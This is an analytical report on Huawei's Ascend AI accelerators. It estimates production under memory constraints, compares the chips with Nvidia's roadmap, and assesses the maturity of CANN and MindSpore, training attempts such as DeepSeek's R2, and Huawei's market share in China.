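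But Huawei's share doesn't depend much on them. Smuggled memory accounts for the 80,000 chips in the list and, indirectly, for about 150,000 of the 910Cs, because memory smuggled in 2025 left more of the stockpile for 2026. Together those chips are worth about 160,000 H100-equivalents. Without them Huawei's share would be 3.1%, and with twice as many it would be 4.5%. The top of Epoch AI's own uncertainty range is 6%.

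H100-equivalents also leave out memory speed, the links between chips and software quality. Epoch AI thinks the measure overstates Huawei's real performance, mainly because CANN is less mature than CUDA.

### The memory bottleneck

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 export controls cut off the supply. Huawei used much of its share in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled HBM and on Chinese manufacturers, mainly CXMT, the country's largest memory maker.

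SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to expand its HBM production from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei would get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% by 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also allowed five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Under these assumptions, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. That is roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year and hardly more than Huawei is making now with foreign help.

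That 1% is a pessimistic count because it leaves out chips like the 950PR that don't need HBM. China could supply the memory for 990,000 of the 1.5 million chips in the 2026 estimate. Those 990,000 chips amount to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. If HBM stayed scarce, Huawei could make more chips of this kind, although they would be poor at decode.

Huawei also compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. Using only Chinese HBM, it would ship 1.4% of Nvidia's total memory bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% of Nvidia's total arithmetic capacity. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic throughout the industry, so a lead of three or four years gives Nvidia less of an advantage in bandwidth. Nvidia's B300, for example, has almost seven times the 950DT's 4-bit arithmetic speed but only twice its memory bandwidth. For a company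 that mainly wants to run finished models, bandwidth is often the better measure, because the speed of decode, the stage that generates the output, depends on it.

Memory should account for less of Huawei's gap with Nvidia by 2028, and processors for more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. It expects those ratios to be 11 and 9 in 2028. The overall gap in computing power would fall from about 200-fold to about 100-fold, and Huawei's weaker processors would account for nearly half of the remaining gap on a logarithmic scale.

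In a more optimistic scenario for 2030, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That output would give China far more computing power of its own than it has now, but it would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Smaller dies now, stacked dies later

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and Huawei relies much more on SMIC to make these. Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield, the share of dies that work.

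Defects fall roughly at random over a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. With *D* defects per square centimetre and a die of area *A*, the simplest model gives a yield of *e*^(−*DA*). Epoch AI illustrates the effect with an assumed yield of 70% for a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and at the same rate only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

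For the Ascend chips, the formula gives a yield of about 18% for a 665-square-millimetre die and 35% for a 400-square-millimetre one. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer produces more than three times as many good ones. SMIC's actual defect rate is not public, but the smaller die would have a higher yield at any plausible rate.

Huawei can't solve the problem by making its transistors much smaller. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and SMIC's next process will add only about 20%. Most of the gains promised for the Ascend 960 and 970 will therefore have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both make manufacturing harder, and larger dies would also reverse some of Huawei's recent gains in yield.

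Huawei's long-term plan is to stack circuits vertically, using a technique it calls LogicFolding. Engineers split a processor's circuits between two layers of silicon and join the layers with dense copper contacts. The transistors stay the same size, but nearly twice as many can fit in the same area, and some signals travel a short distance between layers instead of a long way across the chip. For the first folded phone chip, in 2026, Huawei reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre and 41% less power.

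The first folded Ascend, the 990, is due in 2030. A phone chip is much easier to start with, because it is small and uses perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip uses hundreds and its heat has to escape through the stack. Yield is also a bigger problem for large dies, since both layers have to work. At Epoch AI's illustrative defect rate, about half of stacks made from two phone dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from two 800-square-millimetre dies would.

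China's large chip-packaging industry helps, and US controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Huawei aims to reach the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. But Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own chips in 2028, starting from a 1.6-nanometre process, so LogicFolding may do more to stop Huawei falling further behind than to close the gap.

### What the earlier 960 changes

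Epoch AI forecast that Nvidia's lead per chip would grow to about 17.5-fold in 2027. This is one of the best-known figures in its analysis, but it needs correcting because Huawei has since brought forward the Ascend 960's release. Epoch AI doesn't give its working, but Nvidia's Rubin has about 35 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic and the Ascend 950 has 2, which gives exactly that ratio. Comparing those two chips was reasonable when the 960 was due only at the very end of 2027.

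If the 960DT arrives in the first quarter with 4 petaflops, Rubin, with 35, will have just under nine times its computing power for most of the year. The 960PR would narrow the gap to a little over fourfold in the third quarter, but only for work such as prefill, because its memory is about nine times slower than Rubin's. McGuire's similar forecast of a 17-fold gap also used the old roadmap.

The gap could widen again soon afterwards. Epoch AI expects Rubin Ultra in 2028, and it may be up to twice as fast as Rubin. At twice the speed, it would reach 70 petaflops, again 17.5 times the 960DT's 4. So even with the new date, the forecast may come true a year late.

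The 960DT does not solve the memory shortage either. It has twice the arithmetic speed of the 950DT but also twice the memory, so Huawei gets no more computing power from each gigabyte of HBM. It gets a third less per gigabyte than with the 96 GB version of the 950DT that Epoch AI thinks Huawei is shipping in 2026. The 960PR is more promising because it has four times the 950PR's 4-bit speed with only 1.5 times the memory.

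### More orders than chips

Huawei's announcement of faster chips came with "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up", according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The 60% price rise for the 950DT also suggests that supply is short. Huawei blamed the increase on a component shortage, which is consistent with Epoch AI's view that memory is the constraint.

The higher price also weakens one of the better arguments for the 950DT, its memory speed per dollar. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, which would make the two chips equal on this measure. If $20,000 was the price before the increase, the 950DT now costs $32,000 and offers almost 40% less memory speed per dollar than a B300 at Epoch AI's assumed price.

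Supply is so thin that the 160,000 chips planned by DeepSeek, the largest known customer, would take half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

Foreign customers will have to wait for Huawei's chips. In mid-September Huawei was still exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times. Four days later, Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that the company had put aside its plans for a global launch. Huang's warning that Huawei will replace Nvidia in other countries may yet come true, but for now Huawei doesn't have enough chips to do so.

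## Whether developers and AI labs will leave CUDA

Chinese AI labs are moving inference to Ascend faster than training. DeepSeek, the largest known customer for the new 950DT, wants the chips for running finished models and has no current plan to train on them. Huawei expects that to change in 2027. Apart from supply, the main obstacle is software.

### MindSpore or PyTorch

Huawei can persuade developers to write for MindSpore, or it can let them keep PyTorch and send their work to Ascend through torch_npu.

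PyTorch normally executes each line of Python as it reaches it, so the chip receives one operation at a time. MindSpore can instead compile the whole model before running it. In this "graph mode", a compiler parses the model's source code into a syntax tree, works out the type and shape of each value, and builds a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges are the data passing between them. The graph also includes loops and branches. MindSpore transforms the graph to get the gradients needed for training, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the model's error. Because MindSpore has the whole computation in advance, it can fuse operations and divide the work among many chips before passing anything to CANN.

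The compiler has drawbacks for developers. It accepts only part of Python, and it makes bugs harder to trace because the code that runs is no longer the code someone wrote. MindSpore therefore also has a line-by-line mode. PyTorch, which already ran code line by line, added an optional compiler in 2023, which removed part of MindSpore's advantage.

Even Huawei's own researchers don't always use MindSpore. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Huawei team trained a model that handles both images and text, using software built on Megatron-LM, a library that Nvidia wrote for PyTorch. If Huawei's staff would rather adapt Nvidia's PyTorch code, outside developers have little reason to learn a new framework. MindSpore does have some outside users. Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, said in January 2026 that it had used MindSpore and Ascend servers to train GLM-Image, an image generator.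 But most of the code that Huawei needs to win over is in PyTorch, so torch_npu, which runs PyTorch on Ascend chips, matters more to Huawei's chances than MindSpore does.

### What Huawei opened

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 brought Huawei a wave of complaints and requests from Ascend users. The company answered them that August with a decision to earn its money from hardware and open up its software. Xu repeated the terms in the September keynote:

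- Huawei will open the interfaces of CANN's compiler and virtual instruction set, and fully open-source the rest of CANN. The deadline for the version that runs on the 910B and 910C was 31 December 2025, and later versions will follow as each product launches.
- It will fully open-source its "Mind series" development kits and tools, by the same date.
- It will also fully open-source its openPangu models.

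Unlike the rest of CANN, the compiler will have only an open interface under Huawei's plan. Outsiders can write a new programming language that passes its code to the compiler, but they can't read or repair the compiler itself.

Huawei has since published parts of CANN, including its operator libraries and communication library, on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site. Huawei's own licence for them, the CANN Open Software License Agreement, lets people use, change and share the code only for systems with Huawei's AI processors, so the code isn't open source by the usual definition. MindSpore has the standard Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may adapt it to any chip.

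The restriction hardly affects developers already using Ascend, who can now find out why an operator is slow and fix it. But Cambricon, Hygon and China's other chip designers can't adapt this code to their own processors, so CANN is unlikely to become the basis for a shared Chinese alternative to CUDA unless Huawei changes the terms.

### Thread programming on the Ascend 950

The Ascend 950 should make CUDA code easier to port because its vector cores add support for SIMT ("single instruction, multiple threads"), the programming model CUDA uses. In SIMT, each thread can read from its own memory address and take its own branch. Earlier Ascend chips relied on SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data"), in which one instruction processes a whole block of numbers.

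SIMT helps most with scattered data, as when a recommendation system looks up a few thousand rows in a huge table. In CUDA, a programmer assigns one thread to each item, and each thread fetches its own data. On older Ascend chips, the programmer first had to work out how to gather the items into regular blocks. With SIMT, the programmer can keep the structure of the CUDA code.

Huawei also cut the smallest unit of memory access from 512 bytes to 128. When a program read a single 128-byte row from a table, the older chips fetched four times as much data as it needed.

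Even with SIMT, developers have to translate CUDA programs to run them on Ascend. The fastest CUDA routines rely on instructions specific to Nvidia's tensor cores, and Huawei's cube cores need their own code.

Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, thinks this work will matter less and less. He told reporters in September 2026 that leading labs now write large custom routines in new languages, whose compilers can target different chips. He said these labs care much less about CUDA than they did two years ago, according to 虎嗅网's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026).

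This claim has some merit, though Liao has an interest in making it. When DeepSeek released its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, it published some of the model's new routines in TileLang, one of these languages. But it offered the TileLang versions as readable code for research and released CUDA versions for speed.

### A field study of inference on Ascend

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), by Zheng Yu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, is a detailed account of what the software is like to use. Yu describes setting up two jobs on a single server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. Both used versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model. They ran on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, with a plugin that adapts it to Ascend.

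In one job, the model scored twenty other language models' answers to questions about values and safety, with tens of thousands of prompts for each model. This job used a version that took up about 300 GB, with weights stored mostly as 8-bit numbers. In the other job, Yu used two sets of exam questions, MMMU and MMMU-Pro, to test a 540 GB version that can also read images.

Yu had to write twelve patches to the plugin's source code before both jobs would start and give correct answers. Several of the bugs came from the way the larger model had to be split. The software could divide each layer among at most eight devices, so Yu put some of the layers on one group of eight and the rest on the other. The reference set-up for the text model never splits the layers between groups, so its users had never run the code that does. One bug crashed the system at the first real request, after an apparently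 normal startup. Another merged several streams of data where the two groups met, which corrupted the model's output without producing an error.

Yu also switched off several features that should have sped up the model, because they caused errors or made the service unstable. PyTorch's compiler wasn't available on this set-up either.

Under sustained load, the chips' cores sometimes accessed out-of-range memory addresses, which crashed the process. The error codes gave too little information to find the cause. Yu used a separate program to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it if it failed.

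For the judging job, total throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six streams, dozens of requests were waiting, more of them timed out, and the server completed less work overall. (Each stream evidently carried several requests, so this was not a limit of four users.)

Both jobs eventually worked. The image-reading model scored 57.8% on MMMU and 48.0% on MMMU-Pro, at least as good as the same model in its original framework. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable and that the main cost of using it is engineering time rather than the price of the chips.

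Yu used one server and one version line of the plugin, and deliberately chose models that stress the plugin's least-tested parts. A simpler model would probably have caused less trouble, and later releases will have fixed some of the bugs. Yu also gives no throughput for the same jobs on Nvidia chips, so we can't tell from the study how much slower Ascend was.

Yu's work is still a useful contrast to the paper by Zuo and colleagues, in which engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow got very efficient inference out of the 910C. Those engineers could rewrite whatever was slow, while Yu had to repair the software an ordinary customer gets. Twelve such patches take about as long to write for 16 devices as for 160,000, which is a good reason to expect the largest AI companies to move first.

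### Training on Ascend

Training is harder to move than inference. If a server fails during inference, other servers can take over its requests. During training, thousands of chips update the same weights in step, so one failure can stop them all until the system reloads its last saved state. Even if each chip failed only once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure about every four and a half hours. Silent errors also do more damage in training, because a wrong number can end up in the weights instead of spoiling a single answer.

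DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend is the best-known failure. Epoch AI says that Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

Huawei has had more success with its own models. In May 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips running at 30% of their peak arithmetic speed. This shows that Ascend can train a very large model when the chips' designers run the job, though DeepSeek's attempt failed even with some of those designers on hand.

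MindVL is weaker evidence than it first appears. Chen and colleagues describe it as "trained end-to-end on Ascend NPUs", but the larger version started from the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using Nvidia chips. The Huawei team trained it on another 106 billion tokens, less than 1% as many as DeepSeek had used.

The smaller MindVL matches Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B with about a tenth of the training data. Here too it had a head start, because its image-reading component came from a larger model in the same Qwen family. The project does show that a model of this size can train stably on Ascend. But convolution, a common operation, ran so slowly in Huawei's own CANN 8.0 that the company's researchers replaced it with matrix multiplication.

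GLM-Image is more encouraging for Huawei because an outside company, Zhipu, developed it. Zhipu says it ran the whole training process on Ascend. But GLM-Image has about 16 billion weights, a small fraction of the number in a leading language model, and its larger component started from one of Zhipu's existing language models.

None of these examples involves an outside lab training a leading language model from scratch on Ascend, which DeepSeek tried to do with R2.

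### DeepSeek's plans

DeepSeek still uses Ascend for inference. According to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), it says a shortage of computing power limits the Pro version of its V4 model, and it expects to cut the price sharply once Ascend 950 SuperPoDs arrive in large numbers. The 160,000 chips it wants for Inner Mongolia may take more than a year to deliver.

Reports differ on whether DeepSeek will train on Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says the chips are for inference and that DeepSeek has no current plan to train on them. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Liang expected the first training chips from Huawei as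 early as the fourth quarter. Both reports could be right if DeepSeek plans to test a small batch before it risks another full training run, which would be sensible after its experience with R2.

Xu is more confident. According to a published transcript of the September session with reporters, Xu said AI companies were testing 950DT SuperPoDs for training, with quite good results. Xu expects a lot of training to move to them from 2027, limited by how many Huawei can supply.

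Huawei is also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips. Liao said clusters of about this size would suit the six or seven Chinese labs that he expects to train models of 10 to 40 trillion weights over the next two years. If the cluster uses the 950DT, it would take 80% of Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's 2026 production. Huawei could not then supply both the cluster and DeepSeek's order from one year's output.

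### Market share in China and sales abroad

Huawei and the market research firm IDC disagree about who leads in China. Xu said in September that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia there, according to Huawei's own data, but he added that figures for Nvidia were hard to get. IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 put Nvidia ahead. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 data-centre AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit came third with 7%.

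IDC's figure of 678,000 chips for Nvidia is puzzling because Nvidia had stopped making the H20, and the first H200s didn't reach Chinese customers until August. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which products it counted, or whether they included the banned B200 and B300. If many of the chips were smuggled, Huawei may well have been ahead in legal sales.

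On either count, Nvidia has lost most of the Chinese market. Its share was once about 95%, Huang told AP in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). But shipments are a poor guide to what developers prefer, because many buyers choose Ascend under government pressure or because they can't get Nvidia chips. Developers also write for the chips already in their data centres, where Nvidia chips bought over many years are still running.

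Huawei sells very few chips outside China, and Xu said that they go only to customers who can't get an alternative or want a second supplier. Huawei has gone further in renting out computing power, which needs fewer chips than selling whole systems. On 30 November 2026 it opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas customers, two months after the launch in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says it designed the service to keep a training job running for 40 days and to recover from a failure within 10 minutes. If customers confirm this, it would remove one of the main objections to training on Ascend.

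A cloud service lets foreign developers try CANN without buying a server. The first customers will probably be those with little to lose in the United States, because using the service carries legal risk under US export rules.

### Whether scarcity will improve CANN

Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA but thinks it could catch up. Much of Nvidia's lead in software comes from working with the best AI labs, which push its chips to their limits and find faults. Nvidia then fixes its software and adjusts its next chip. Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei. They are short of computing power, so they have a strong reason to get the most out of each chip, and export controls push more of their work onto Ascend. They also publish more of their model designs than American labs do, which would help Huawei plan its hardware.

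Huawei's recent behaviour supports the argument. It opened CANN after customers complained, and says it drew on their requests in planning its newer chips. DeepSeek has also shown that scarcity can lead engineers to improve software. Its engineers wrote unusually low-level code to make up for the slow links between Nvidia's H800 chips.

But DeepSeek did that work on Nvidia chips, and scarcity can also make a lab more cautious. A company short of computing power can't easily use weeks of it to find Huawei's bugs while its competitors train on hardware that works. R2 is an example of the setbacks that can result. The faults that matter most for training appear only when someone trains at full scale, so a lab that uses Ascend only for inference will never report them. Epoch AI acknowledges that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

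Chinese labs will soon find it harder to train models in foreign data centres, because the new US rule on those centres will apply to existing arrangements from mid-February 2027. Huawei expects to begin large-scale deliveries of the 950DT at about the same time. Some labs may then have to choose between training on Ascend and training less. Those that choose Ascend would give CANN the demanding users it has lacked.
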